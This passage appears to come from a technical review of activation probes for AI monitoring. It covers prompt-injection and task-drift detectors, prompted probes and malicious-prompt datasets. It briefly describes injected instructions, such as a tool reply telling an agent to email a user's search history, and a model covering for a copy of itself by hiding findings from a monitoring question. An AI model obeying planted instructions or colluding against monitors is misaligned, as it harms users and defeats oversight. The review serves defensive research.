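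Tillman and Mossing offer this explanation of their results as a hypothesis. The autoencoder probe gives it some support, because that probe also collects evidence from the whole passage and, with enough labels, does about as well without a question. Asking the question therefore seems mostly to gather information that the activations already contain.

The position of the question also supports this. Asking the question only after the passage cannot change how the model processes the passage, yet it improved the probe almost as much as asking both before and after it, so most of the gain must arise at the tokens after the passage.

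Laubrock found something similar by copying activations between versions of a model from before and after fine-tuning, which gave different answers about who had written a text. From the middle layers upwards, copying the activations at the tokens after the text transferred the difference in answers, but copying those of the text itself did not. In one of the two models tested, the text's activations also contributed in the lower layers. This locates a change caused by training, which is not quite the same as locating the judgement, but both seem to depend on the tokens after the text.

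A bare word such as "camel" comes with no long passage to gather evidence from. If the desert question helps there, it is more likely because the model retrieves knowledge about camels that it would not otherwise bring to the last token. Tillman and Mossing suggest that a question could in principle have this effect too, but they doubt that it matters for monitoring, since the autoencoder probe did as well without a question. However, their passages usually state the evidence explicitly, so their result is only weak evidence about questions on single objects.

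### The cost of each question

A prompted probe needs the same extra run through the model as asking the model directly, so the choice between reading the answer and training a probe depends on whether labels are available, not on computing time.

The order of question and passage makes a large difference when there are several questions. Let P be the number of tokens in the passage, S the number in each question and N the number of questions. If each question comes first, the passage's activations depend on it, and the model has to process everything again each time. If the questions come last, the model can process the passage once and reuse the result:

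question first: N · (P + S) tokens

question last: P + N · S tokens

A monitor that asks ten questions of 20 tokens each about a 500-token passage processes 5,200 tokens if it processes the passage again for each question, but 700 if it processes the passage once and puts the questions after it (own calculation, which assumes every token takes the same compute). LeVi and colleagues put their instruction first, so a monitor built the same way would have to process the passage again for each question.

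Tillman and Mossing also warn that a model that has learned to cover for another copy of itself might respond to the monitoring question by hiding what it has found. A raw probe involves no question, so it cannot trigger this behaviour. They saw no sign of it in GPT-4o, which had no particular reason to behave that way.

They acknowledge that their results for asking the model are probably too low, because they did little to improve the wording of the questions and the model had to answer without first writing out any reasoning. They also mention, without giving figures, that a much smaller model trained specifically for moderation did as well as their best method or slightly better.

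### Preferences between two answers

The method without labels failed to beat asking on GPT-4o, but a different label-free method beat asking on a large range of open models. In *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*, Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied language models that judge which of two texts is better. Developers often use models for this because they are faster than people, but a model's choice can depend on irrelevant things such as which text comes first.

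The prompt presents both texts and asks, for example, which summary is more coherent. The researchers then write the beginning of the model's reply themselves, once ending in "Choice 1" and once in "Choice 2", and record the activation at the final "1" or "2" after the last layer. They remove the average "1" and the average "2" activation, as in CCS, and then subtract one member of each pair from the other. With φ̃ for the centred activations, the probe's estimate that Choice 1 is better is

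P(Choice 1) = σ(w · [φ̃(x₁) − φ̃(x₂)]).

The direction w comes either from logistic regression on human preferences or, without labels, from the main direction of variation in the differences. Maiya and colleagues took differences between two versions of one prompt. Both versions contain the same texts and the same question, so most of what is unrelated to the choice cancels. Tillman and Mossing took differences between different passages, which also vary in topic, length and style. This may be why the label-free method did better for Maiya and colleagues than on GPT-4o.

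They compared probing with asking the model directly, using models from four families with between 0.5 and 123 billion parameters. To score the model's own choice, they compared the probabilities it gave to "1" and "2" and averaged over both orders of the texts, which removes a constant preference for the first position. Asking and probing both took two runs per example, so neither had an advantage in compute.

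On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers that people have compared, both kinds of probe reached an F1 score of about 0.8 and did better than asking the model. (F1 combines the share of positive predictions that are right with the share of positives found, and is 1 for a perfect classifier.) For every model except the smallest, the label-free probe also beat asking on six other datasets, three about text quality and three about common sense. Using this probe on a small model nearly always worked better than asking a much larger model of the same family. Probes trained on 5,000 labelled examples often did better still, and for the Gemma 2 models they beat fine-tuning the whole model on the same examples.

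Maiya and colleagues trained a probe on each of the six datasets and tested it on the other five. The table gives the lowest and highest F1 score on each test dataset for Llama-3.1-70B.

| Test dataset | Probes trained with labels | Probes trained without labels |
|---|---|---|
| NEWSROOM (news summaries) | 0.63–0.78 | 0.77 |
| SummEval (news summaries) | 0.58–0.77 | 0.76 |
| HANNA (short stories) | 0.59–0.71 | 0.70–0.71 |
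| ROCStories (story endings) | 0.71–0.99 | 0.98–0.99 |
| MCTACO (time and common sense) | 0.67–0.96 | 0.95 |
| CaTeRS (order of events) | 0.62–0.77 | 0.78 |

The choice of training dataset made almost no difference to a label-free probe's accuracy. A probe trained only on news summaries picked the sensible ending of a story about as reliably as one trained only on questions about time. The label-free probes' directions were also similar to each other, whereas the labelled probes' directions had little in common. The label-free probes all seem to have found one general direction for "this choice is right", while the labels seem to have shifted the other probes towards features specific to their training datasets.

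It is less clear that the model uses this direction. Maiya and colleagues removed it from the last token's activation x after every layer,

x′ = x − [(x · p) / (p · p)] p,

where p is the probe's direction, and then asked the model for its choice as before. On MT-Bench the F1 score of the answers changed by at most 0.03. They count this as evidence against the idea that the model relies on the direction when it compares texts. Other directions may contain the same information, though. The probe also reads the activation at "1" or "2", after the choice is already on the page, while the model computes its own answer one token earlier. The direction may therefore represent whether a stated choice fits, and the model may compute its preference in some other way.

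The study takes every activation after the question, so the comparison shows the advantage of probing over asking, but not the effect of the question. The labels are human preferences, so a probe that agrees with them better than the model's answer does may have found either the model's preference or what people like in a text.

### Activation differences for task drift

Since at least 2024, researchers have subtracted one activation from another to see how a model reacts to new text. In *Get my drift?*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024) used this method to try to detect prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in a document that the model reads for a user. For example, a user might ask for a summary of an email that contains the sentence "Now write a poem instead". The researchers call any departure from the user's task, even a harmless one, "task drift", because the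 model should never take orders from a document.

They record an activation for the user's task alone and another for the task followed by the document. The difference is

Δ = A(task‖document) − A(task).

Here both activations include the instruction, and only one includes the document. An activation shift instead keeps the input in both and adds the instruction to one. Subtracting A(task) is meant to remove the user's task, which could be almost anything, and leave the effect of the document. Most of the experiments also placed both texts in a template that asked the model to list all the requests it was about to carry out. The activations were read at the last token, before the model wrote anything.

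To make the training data, Abdelnabi and colleagues took paragraphs from Wikipedia and inserted an instruction into a copy of each one, at the beginning, in the middle or at the end. This gave 418,110 clean examples and as many with an inserted instruction. The inserted tasks were ordinary ones such as trivia questions. The 62,268 test examples instead contained programming tasks, malicious requests and jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training), none of which appeared in training. A logistic regression on Δ reached these AUROCs:

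| Model | Layer 0 | Layer 15 | Best layer tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.701 | 0.993 | 0.999 |
| Llama-3 8B | 0.738 | 0.989 | 0.994 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.829 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Phi-3 3.8B | 0.724 | 0.993 | 0.998 |
| Phi-3 14B | 0.616 | 0.989 | 0.996 |
| Llama-3 70B | 0.668 | 0.994 | 0.994 |

The request to list all tasks was unnecessary for this probe. Without it, the AUROC for Mistral 7B was still at least 0.995 at every layer tested except layer 0. This is consistent with the benefit that Tillman and Mossing found, because the user's task is itself an instruction and the score was already close to the maximum. All these scores come from activation differences, so they also don't measure how much the subtraction contributed.

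The researchers labelled an example positive if they had inserted an instruction, whether or not the model followed it. They tested whether the model's response mattered using a second detector, a small network that turns each pair of activations into a distance, which should be short for clean documents. The distances were about the same whether the model had carried out the inserted task, refused it or ignored it, so the detector does not predict what the model will do.

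The difference depends on more than the wording of the text, however. Abdelnabi and colleagues had Mixtral summarise ordinary ChatGPT conversations, which contain many requests unrelated to the summary. The average distance was 1.15, compared with 0.55 for clean documents and 1.57 for documents with inserted instructions. When the user's task included a firm instruction to ignore any requests in the conversation, the distance fell to 0.54. In another test, on Phi-3 3.8B, both classes contained the same questions, but the clean texts worked them into the prose ("you may be wondering …"). Early layers did little better than guessing, while later ones reached 0.989 or more. The difference may reflect whether the model processes a piece of text as a request, regardless of whether it then acts on it. The researchers are unsure what the activations capture, but suspect it could be something structural,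 since much of the drift is detectable even in early layers.

*Defending against Indirect Prompt Injection by Instruction Detection* (2025) later reported that the method's accuracy was about 71% when the inserted instruction closely resembled the user's, compared with more than 99% for the paper's own detector. Abdelnabi and colleagues had reported AUROCs of up to 0.999 when both tasks were translations into different languages. The results may be compatible, because accuracy depends on the threshold and AUROC does not. The lower figure also comes from a paper proposing a competing method.

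Asking models directly has also improved since then. When Abdelnabi and colleagues had models list their tasks, the replies were often vague ("I will understand the context") or mentioned tasks that nobody had given. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) instead told general-purpose models what the user had requested and had them judge each new piece of text. On two benchmarks for AI agents, a Qwen model caught 57.4% and 54.3% of the injections and a Llama model caught 55.3% and 78.3%, with false alarms on 1% of harmless texts. The best dedicated detectors still did better. The paper tried only one wording of the question, which could explain part of the gap.

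High scores on constructed labels can also come from clues unrelated to instructions. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, studied ordinary probes on agents that read emails, files and web pages. In the usual test, the harmless examples come from other moments in the same attacked conversations. A classifier given only the position in the conversation and the lengths of the texts, and no activations, reached AUROCs between 0.91 and 0.98, compared with 0.97 to 1.00 for the probes.

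Kale and Vishwanath then compared each attack with the same point in a conversation without the injection. In applications seen in training, the probes' median AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.87. At the default threshold, they wrongly flagged 80% of the clean versions and 98% of harmless notices formatted like an attack. Adding such examples to the training data and using a different linear classifier cut these rates to 17% and 11%.

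These problems apply only partly to activation differences. Kale and Vishwanath point out that comparing activations before and after a document holds the conversation fixed, so position should be less of a clue. But the difference still reflects the document's length and formatting. To keep length from being a clue, Abdelnabi and colleagues included longer clean documents in the test.

A classifier based on word frequencies, trained on the improved data, distinguished attacks from their clean versions at least as well as the probe did. But with a threshold set on familiar applications, it caught only 38% of the attacks that had fooled the agent in unfamiliar ones, while the probe caught 82%. A researcher who constructs the examples, and so knows their labels, can therefore build a useful detector. However, a high AUROC alone is poor evidence that a probe has read the model's judgement, because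 a classifier that uses only word frequencies can also do well on the same labels.

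## The shift caused by a fixed instruction and its eight variants

Where Abdelnabi and colleagues added a document to the user's task, LeVi and colleagues add a fixed instruction to every input. They call their method Mining via Activation Geometry, or MAG. With the desert question, it works like this:

1. Choose an instruction Q, here "Is it found in the desert? Object:", and use the same wording for every input.
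2. Run the model on the input p alone, for example "camel", and record A(p) at the last token after the final layer.
3. Run the model on Q‖p and record A(Q‖p) at the same reading point.
4. Subtract the two to get the activation shift, Δ(p) = A(Q‖p) − A(p).
5. Ask the model for a yes or a no on each input and keep its verdict as the self-label y(p).
6. Train a logistic regression to predict y(p) from A(p), A(Q‖p) or Δ(p), and test it on inputs left out of training.

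The instruction can also be background information. One such instruction is a short story about a man named Bob who rode a desert animal in Egypt. It ends with "Could it be", so that the input completes the question.

### An example with two numbers

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show what the subtraction does. The values in this example are invented.

| Object | Verdict | A(p) | A(Q‖p) | Activation shift |
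|---|---|---|---|---|
| camel | yes | (5, 1) | (6, 3) | (1, 2) |
| cactus | yes | (3, 0) | (4, 2) | (1, 2) |
| piano | no | (1, 1) | (2, −1) | (1, −2) |
| coin | no | (4, 0) | (5, −2) | (1, −2) |

No linear probe can separate yes from no in the raw activations, because the line segment from camel to cactus crosses the one from piano to coin. When the question comes first, the activation's second number is positive for every yes and negative for every no. Camel and cactus also have the same shift.

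The mean shift is (1, 0). It is the same for all four objects, so it says nothing about which of them belong in the desert. To get that information, we have to average the shifts separately for each verdict and subtract:

(1, 2) − (1, −2) = (0, 4).

This is the class-mean direction of the shifts, and it points along the second number, where the verdicts differ. (In the formulas of LeVi and colleagues, a superscript minus marks the yes class, so their v⁻ − v⁺ is also yes minus no.)

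Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, had already used the mean shift to study instructions about the form of a reply. They paired requests such as "List some facts about Lionel Messi" with versions that also asked for, say, JSON output. Averaging the shifts over many requests removes what is specific to each request and leaves the effect of the instruction. They multiplied the mean shift by the unembedding matrix to see which tokens it favoured. The shift for JSON favoured tokens such as an opening curly bracket and "json", and the shift for German favoured "die" and "im". When they added such shifts to the activations of requests that lacked the instruction, four models met the missing requirement about 30% of the time, up from about 10%.

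The mean shift of the desert question probably works similarly, preparing the model to answer yes or no without favouring either. This would explain why adding it changed hardly any answers in LeVi and colleagues' steering experiments, while adding the class-mean direction changed most of them.

They also measure how much of an instruction's effect the mean shift v accounts for. They add v to each raw activation, compare the result with the real prefixed activation, and divide the average error by the average length of the shifts:

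ε = mean ‖A(Q‖p) − (A(p) + v)‖ / mean ‖A(Q‖p) − A(p)‖.

ε is 0 when the reconstruction is perfect and 1 when adding v is no better than adding nothing. In the example, camel's reconstruction is (6, 1) instead of (6, 3), an error of 2, and the other three objects have the same error. Each shift has a length of √5, so ε is 2/√5, or about 0.89.

LeVi and colleagues treat a low ε as the sign of a useful feature, but this is hard to reconcile with their claim that the question makes the verdict easier to read. If ε were 0, every input would move by exactly v, and a linear probe could do no better on the prefixed activations than on the raw ones. Any information the question adds about a particular object must therefore be in the part of the shift that v misses. The reported values run from 0.59 to 0.97, so that part is large enough to contain such information, though much of it may have nothing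 to do with the answer.

### When subtraction only adds noise

Subtracting the raw activation worked well in the example because the differences between camel and cactus were the same in A(p) and A(Q‖p). Suppose instead that the second number is always 2 for a yes and −2 for a no when the question is in front, but in the raw activations it depends on something irrelevant, such as the length of the reply the model is preparing to the bare word.

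| Object | Verdict | Second number, raw | Second number, prefixed | Second number, shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| camel | yes | 5 | 2 | −3 |
| cactus | yes | −5 | 2 | 7 |
| piano | no | 5 | −2 | −7 |
| coin | no | −5 | −2 | 3 |

The prefixed activations separate the verdicts perfectly. After the subtraction, coin scores higher than camel, and the AUROC falls from 1 to 0.75.

Which case applies depends on how much of the raw activation survives when the question comes first. Take any direction, and let R be an input's score along it in the raw activation and X its score in the prefixed one. Within a class, the spread of the difference is

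Var(X − R) = Var(X) + Var(R) − 2 Cov(X, R),

so subtracting R reduces the spread only if Cov(X, R) is more than half of Var(R) (own derivation). Put differently, when two inputs differ by one unit in R, they must on average differ by more than half a unit in X. In the first example, the whole unit carried over, and in the second, none of it did.

Subtraction can also remove part of the judgement. Because averages subtract just as single activations do, the class-mean direction of the shifts equals the class-mean direction of the prefixed activations minus that of the raw ones. A model may well represent that camels live in deserts as soon as it reads "camel", and if that information points in the same direction with and without the question, the subtraction removes it. None of the eight variants gives the probe both activations side by side, which would be safer because training could then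 set how much of A(p) to subtract.

### The eight variants

For each input, LeVi and colleagues define eight vectors, which they call operators. The symbol ∅ stands for an empty input, so A(∅) is the activation for the chat template with nothing in it. E is a fixed text with worked examples.

| Variant | Formula | Difference from the prefixed activation |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | A(p) | Leaves out the instruction |
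| Prefixed | A(Q‖p) | None |
| InputDelta | A(Q‖p) − A(p) | Subtracts the raw activation, which gives the activation shift |
| QuestionDelta | A(Q‖p) − A(Q) | Subtracts the activation for the instruction alone |
| Interaction | A(Q‖p) − A(Q) − A(p) + A(∅) | Subtracts both and adds back the empty template |
| Answered | A(Q‖p‖y(p)) | Puts the model's verdict after the input |
| Verdict | A(y(p)) | Keeps only the word "yes" or "no" |
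| FewShot | A(E‖Q‖p) | Puts worked examples before the instruction |

Interaction is the least obvious of these. If the instruction and the input each made their own contribution to the activation, regardless of the other, then A(Q‖p) would equal

A(∅) + [A(Q) − A(∅)] + [A(p) − A(∅)] = A(Q) + A(p) − A(∅).

Interaction is the real activation minus this prediction. It is zero if the two contributions add up, so any remainder comes from combining the question with this particular object. The formula adds A(∅) back because A(Q) and A(p) both include the effect of the template, so subtracting them removes it twice. In the first example, if A(∅) were (2, 0) and A(Q) were (3, 0), Interaction would be (0, 2) for camel and cactus and (0, −2) for piano and coin.

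According to LeVi and colleagues, the activation shift combines the effects of four mechanisms: information that attention copies directly from the instruction, changes in how much attention each input token receives, the nonlinear feed-forward layers, and interactions between later attention heads. They designed the variants to isolate parts of this mixture. But all four mechanisms contribute to every vector in the table, so subtracting one vector from another can remove the effect of a piece of text but can't separate attention from the feed-forward layers.

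### Variants that give the same probe

For a linear probe, two of the subtractions make no difference at all. The instruction is the same for every input, so A(Q) is a single fixed vector. A probe with weights w and intercept b gives QuestionDelta the score

w · [A(Q‖p) − A(Q)] + b = w · A(Q‖p) + [b − w · A(Q)].

The last bracket is a fixed number, so this is a probe on the prefixed activation with the same weights and a different intercept. Any scores that a linear probe can produce from QuestionDelta, another can produce from Prefixed, and the other way round. The same argument applies to InputDelta and Interaction, because

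Interaction = InputDelta − [A(Q) − A(∅)],

and the bracket is again the same for every input (own derivation). The class-mean directions are identical too, since a fixed vector cancels when we subtract one class average from the other.

Logistic regression without regularisation (a penalty on large weights) therefore has the same best fit for both members of each pair. This also holds with a penalty that excludes the intercept, which is a common default. Small differences could remain in practice, because a probe with thousands of weights and only 79 training examples can nearly always separate them perfectly. Without a penalty, the weights then grow until the software stops, and the stopping point can depend on the fixed vector. LeVi and colleagues do not give their regularisation, and they report probe results only for Direct, Prefixed and InputDelta.

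Abdelnabi and colleagues used a subtraction of the same form as QuestionDelta, with the user's task in place of Q. In their data, however, the task varies between examples, so the vector they subtract also varies, and an intercept cannot replace it.

Constants can matter for other measures. LeVi and colleagues also use the variants to compare whole datasets and predict which one would most improve a detector of malicious prompts. Cosine similarity depends on the position of the origin, so Prefixed and QuestionDelta can give different results in this comparison. Euclidean distance does not change when we subtract the same vector from both points, so InputDelta and Interaction should make identical predictions. Yet the correlation between predicted and actual performance was 0.36 for InputDelta and −0.03 for Interaction. A constant cannot cause this difference, so the calculation probably included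 a step the paper does not describe, such as rescaling every vector to the same length.

### Variants that contain the answer

Answered and Verdict raise a more basic problem, because their input includes the self-label. For Answered, the text ends with the model's own "yes" or "no", so a probe can predict the self-label by recognising this word, without reading any judgement. Verdict uses only this word, so it takes just two values, A("yes") and A("no"), and a probe separates the self-labels perfectly as long as these differ. Neither variant can show that a question makes a judgement easier to read, and LeVi and colleagues sensibly leave both out of their probe results.

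They do use them to compare datasets, where the label is not the thing to predict. The average of the Verdict vectors over a dataset then depends only on the share s of prompts with a yes verdict:

s · A("yes") + (1 − s) · A("no").

One of LeVi and colleagues' measures compares only the prompts that the model labelled malicious. By the formula, all of these prompts have the same Verdict vector, so the cosine similarity between any two datasets is exactly 1 and the measure cannot rank the pairs. They nevertheless report a correlation of 0.18 for it and include it in their best pair of predictors for these class-specific comparisons. Either they computed the measure differently from the formula or rounding errors broke the ties.

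### The model's own score as the missing baseline

The most important limitation concerns Prefixed itself. As explained earlier, the model computes its verdict from this very activation, A(Q‖p), and the verdict is "yes" when the margin m is above zero. We can write m in terms of the activation a before its final rescaling. In Llama-style models, this step divides a by its root mean square r(a) and multiplies each number by a learned factor from a list g. With u for the "yes" row of the unembedding matrix minus the "no" row, and ⊙ for multiplication number by number,

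m = u · (g ⊙ a) / r(a) = (u ⊙ g) · a / r(a).

Since r(a) is always positive, it has no effect on the sign of m. The self-label is therefore 1 exactly when

(u ⊙ g) · A(Q‖p) > 0

This is my own derivation. The left side is a linear probe that needs no training because its weights are already part of the model. If the self-label comes from the same prompt as the activation, both this probe and the margin have an accuracy of 100% and an AUROC of 1 by definition.

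The result is exact if the verdict compares one "yes" token with one "no" token. If the software also accepts "Yes" with a capital letter, the verdict depends on several rows of the matrix and the boundary may bend slightly. LeVi and colleagues define the self-label by comparing the two probabilities, but also say they obtained it by greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. Both methods give the same label whenever that token is one of the two answers.

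A trained probe on A(Q‖p) can therefore only approximate a rule that the model already contains. For malicious prompts, the instruction itself calls for a yes-or-no answer, and the paper lists no separate prompt for labelling. If the labels came from the same prompt, a direction that separates them was certain to exist, so the AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.66 on prefixed activations reflect how poorly the probes found it, not a lack of information in the activations.

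For the objects, the labelling prompt adds "Answer in yes or no only" at the beginning, while the instruction used for the activations does not. The verdict therefore comes from a slightly different activation, and the margin on Q‖p may not predict it perfectly. The margin would still be the natural baseline, and calculating it takes one multiplication per saved activation. LeVi and colleagues do not report it for either experiment.

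Jang and colleagues report how well the margin predicts dataset labels, which it need not match. The margin had an average AUROC of 0.788 for whether a proposed answer was correct, compared with 0.815 for the class-mean direction. The gap was smaller for entailment, meaning whether one statement follows from another (0.864 against 0.866), and for whether a response was safe (0.894 against 0.903). So under an ordinary yes-or-no question, most of what the class-mean direction could read was already in the margin.

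They also trained class-mean directions on the models' own verdicts. With the expression subspace removed, these directions predicted the verdicts with a median AUROC of 0.924. The removal may have reduced accuracy somewhat, but there is also no particular reason to expect class averages to point along u ⊙ g, because they reflect everything that differs between the two groups of inputs, such as topic or difficulty.

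The same derivation clarifies when the activation shift could help. Applied to Δ(p), the model's own direction gives

(u ⊙ g) · A(Q‖p) − (u ⊙ g) · A(p).

The first term determines the verdict. The second measures whether the model is more likely to begin its reply to the bare word "camel" with "yes" or "no", which has little to do with deserts. If the label comes from the same prompt and there are enough training examples, a probe on the shift could therefore match a probe on the prefixed activation but never beat it. With 79 examples, the probe on the shift can do better, as it did in most of the object experiments, because cancelling what the two activations share may make the right direction easier to find. So a better score for the shift is evidence that the verdict is easier to learn from a small training set, not that the shift contains more information about it.

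There is also little practical reason to predict a verdict from A(Q‖p), because anyone who has this activation can read the answer directly. A probe on A(p) at least predicts the answer before anyone asks the question. The interesting tests of probes on A(Q‖p) use a target other than the verdict on the same prompt.

### How unsupervised the method is

The paper's title calls the method unsupervised, which is accurate for the activation shift and the mean shift because they can be computed without any labels. The probes and the class-mean directions require class labels, and LeVi and colleagues use the self-labels for this. Training a logistic regression on self-labels is ordinary supervised learning with the model as the annotator. Contrast-Consistent Search is unsupervised in a stricter sense, because its training uses neither an answer key nor the model's answers.

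Self-labels are easy to produce, but they reproduce the model's errors. The small model that answered "yes" to every logic question would have given every input the same label, and a probe cannot learn from a single class, however informative the activations are. Moving the threshold on the margin until half the inputs count as positive would create two classes, but it would mislabel some objects in the desert question, because well under half of them belong in the desert.

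The method of LeVi and colleagues starts from a human concept defined by a sentence. They present it as an alternative to methods that start from labelled examples of a concept, which may reflect human biases, but someone still has to decide that "malicious" is the right word and that a prompt injection counts as malicious. The wording can matter a great deal, as it did for the deception probes of Natarajan and colleagues. LeVi and colleagues used only one wording for each question, so we can't tell from their results how much the wording affected them.

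## Experiment on malicious prompts

The question about malicious prompts has the most obvious use of those that LeVi and colleagues put before their inputs, because developers increasingly screen a model's inputs with probes. The instruction begins "Answer in yes or no only" and continues "For the given prompt, decide if it is a prompt injection or malicious instruction". The word "Prompt:" follows, and then the text, without quotation marks.

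The texts come from 18 public datasets, about 100 from each. The shares of malicious texts below are from Fomin, who used larger samples of the same datasets.

| Kind of text | Datasets | Share labelled malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | AdvBench, HarmBench | 100% |
| Jailbreaks | WildJailbreak, Yanismiraoui | 90.5%, 100% |
| Instructions planted in emails, code or tool output | BIPIA, InjecAgent, LLMail | 95.3%, 100%, 100% |
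| Attempts to extract a secret | Mosscap, Gandalf | 100% |
| Attacks mixed with harmless prompts | Jayavibhav, Qualifire, SafeGuard, Deepset | 49.7%, 40.0%, 30.3%, 37.2% |
| Harmless texts | Enron, OpenOrca, Dolly, 10k Prompts, SoftAge | 0% |

The malicious texts have little in common. AdvBench contains plain requests for something dangerous, such as a tutorial on making a bomb. In InjecAgent, the user asks for something ordinary, such as the details of a laptop, and the attack is an instruction in the shopping tool's reply to email someone the user's search history. Mosscap consists of attempts to make a model reveal a password.

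LeVi and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-32B on each text with and without the instruction, and trained their probes on the self-labels. Like Fomin, they tested each probe on a dataset left out of its training.

### A small gain from the question

In the table, recall is the share of the model's "malicious" verdicts that the probe predicted, and a false alarm is a prompt that the probe classified as malicious but the model did not. The rows for always answering "no" are this report's own calculations.

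| Model | Probe reads | Accuracy | Recall | False alarms | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Raw activation | 63.3% | 32.0% | 24.9% | 0.564 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Prefixed activation | 65.3% | 39.1% | 24.8% | 0.602 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Activation shift | 65.1% | 34.8% | 24.3% | 0.558 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Nothing (always "no") | 67.9% | 0% | 0% | 0.500 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Raw activation | 62.5% | 46.3% | 30.6% | 0.615 |
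| Gemma-2-9B | Prefixed activation | 65.8% | 44.8% | 22.9% | 0.657 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Activation shift | 62.7% | 43.6% | 29.4% | 0.599 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Nothing (always "no") | 63.2% | 0% | 0% | 0.500 |

The instruction raised the AUROC by 0.038 on Llama and 0.042 on Gemma. Subtracting the raw activation removed the whole gain and left the probe slightly worse than one on the raw activation alone.

If the prompts were independent, each AUROC would have a standard error of about 0.015 (own calculation), so gains of this size are unlikely to be pure chance. But prompts from the same source resemble each other, so the true uncertainty is larger. Recall on Gemma fell from 46.3% to 44.8%, although LeVi and colleagues write that their method beat the raw activation on every measure in both models. They also write that it did so consistently across all 18 held-out datasets, but readers can't check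 this because the tables don't include results for individual datasets.

Only one of the probes is more accurate than always predicting "not malicious". Llama gave this verdict on 1,200 of 1,768 prompts, so always predicting it is right 67.9% of the time, and all three Llama probes do worse. Gemma gave it on 1,132 of 1,792 prompts, or 63.2%, and only the probe on the prefixed activation does better, by 2.6 points.

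A badly placed threshold could explain the low accuracies, but not the low AUROCs, which don't depend on a threshold. The Llama probe's AUROC of 0.602 means that it ranks a positive prompt above a negative one only about three times out of five. The area under the precision-recall curve doesn't depend on a threshold either. Random guessing would score about the share of positives, which is 0.32 on Llama and 0.37 on Gemma (own calculation), while the probes on prefixed activations reached 0.43 and 0.52.

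Qwen-2.5-32B labelled only 15 of its 1,800 prompts malicious, so its results are weak evidence. The AUROC was 0.750 for the raw activation, 0.617 for the prefixed activation and 0.765 for the shift. With 15 positives, each AUROC has a standard error of 0.07 to 0.08 (own calculation), and most of the held-out datasets must have contained few positives or none.

### Why the scores are so low

Since the model computes its verdict from the prefixed activation, the low scores there must be due to the probes. With only about 1,700 training prompts, many directions fit the training set perfectly. Some of them reflect patterns specific to particular sources, such as a model often answering "yes" to emails, and are useless on sources that weren't in the training set.

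The raw activations contain a much clearer signal about the dataset labels. Fomin's probe on Llama's raw activations reached an AUROC of 0.912 on sources left out of training, whereas the raw probe trained on the model's verdicts reached 0.564. The comparison isn't exact, because Fomin had about 105,000 prompts and ranked prompts from all sources together. Ranking prompts within a single source is harder, and Fomin's AUROC for single sources ranged from 0.655 on BIPIA to 0.994 on SafeGuard.

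The figures of LeVi and colleagues may be averages of such single-source results. On Llama, a recall of 39.1% and a false-alarm rate of 24.8% would give an accuracy of 63.6% over all prompts (own calculation), but the published accuracy is 65.3%. The other rows have similar gaps. The most likely explanation is that they calculated each rate separately for every held-out dataset and then averaged the results, so a dataset with three "malicious" verdicts counts as much as one with ninety.

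The failure of the subtraction is easier to explain. Adding the mean shift to a raw activation left 97% of the distance to the prefixed activation on Llama and 90% on Gemma, measured by the ε defined earlier, so the instruction shifts each prompt's activation differently. This could be the case described earlier, in which subtraction mostly adds noise. If the raw activations vary much more between prompts than the prefixed ones do, most of the variation in the shift comes from the raw activation with its sign reversed. A probe on the shift should then do about as well as one on the raw activation, and it does (0.558 against 0.564 on Llama, 0.599 against 0.615 on Gemma).

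### Asking for any classification at all

LeVi and colleagues did not try an unrelated question, so we can't tell from their results whether the gain comes from the word "malicious" or from asking for a classification of any kind. Putting the desert question before the same 1,800 prompts would have been a simple control. LeVi's two coauthors, David and Fomin, later ran a similar control in *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026). They used 13 of the 18 datasets, with up to 2,000 prompts from each, and varied a short text placed after the prompt. They trained probes on dataset labels, leaving out one dataset at a time, and did not subtract activations.

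One version of the text told the model to start its reply with "Input is" followed by the class, "malicious" or "benign". Another was identical except that it called the classes "A" and "B" without explaining them. The table shows how much each text changed the AUROC, in hundredths, averaged over nine datasets that contain attacks.

| Text after the prompt | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-4-12B |
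|---|---|---|---|
| An unrelated fact about the ocean | −0.1 | +0.1 | +1.3 |
| A request to read the message carefully | −0.4 | +0.8 | +0.6 |
| Classify by grammar | +2.0 | +0.9 | +2.3 |
| Classify by length | −1.6 | +1.2 | +3.1 |
| Classify as A or B | +3.6 | +1.2 | +2.7 |
| Classify as malicious or benign | +3.8 | +0.6 | +3.2 |

Asking for A or B helped about as much as asking for malicious or benign. The letters are meaningless, so the gain cannot depend on an instruction to judge whether the prompt is malicious. It might still depend on such a judgement if models trained for safety assess every prompt for danger and any request to classify brings the result to the last token. David and Fomin consider this possibility and a more general one, that asking for a classification makes every property of the prompt easier to read. They suggest testing the same texts on a target unrelated to safety,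 such as the type of task.

The meaning of the classes did matter when the threshold allowed false alarms on only 1% of harmless prompts. On Llama, naming the classes "malicious" and "benign" raised the share of attacks caught by 19.6 points, while naming them "A" and "B" lowered it by 8.4 points. On Gemma, the same names raised it by 24.2 and 17.6 points, and on Qwen there was hardly any difference. A monitor would have to run at a threshold like this, so naming the criterion is worthwhile in practice, although the share caught at a single strict threshold is noisy.

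All these probes read only the last token. David and Fomin also tested probes that combine the activations of all tokens. Even the fact about the ocean raised the AUROC of the four combined probes on Llama's final layer by 0.015 on average, compared with about 0.019 for the malicious-or-benign text (own calculation). Much of the benefit for these probes seems to come from giving the model a few more tokens after the prompt, regardless of their content.

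The gains for Llama and Gemma are about the size of those that LeVi and colleagues found, but this may be a coincidence, because the two experiments differ in their labels, the position of the instruction and one of the two models. A gain of 0.04 is not good evidence that the question made the model judge maliciousness and that the probe read this judgement.

### Two meanings of "malicious"

The self-labels raise a more serious doubt than the probes. Llama's verdicts differed from the dataset labels on 951 prompts and Gemma's on 979, or 54% and 55% of the total (own calculation). LeVi and colleagues do not report how many of these disagreements were missed attacks and how many were harmless prompts labelled malicious, but we can estimate this from the datasets.

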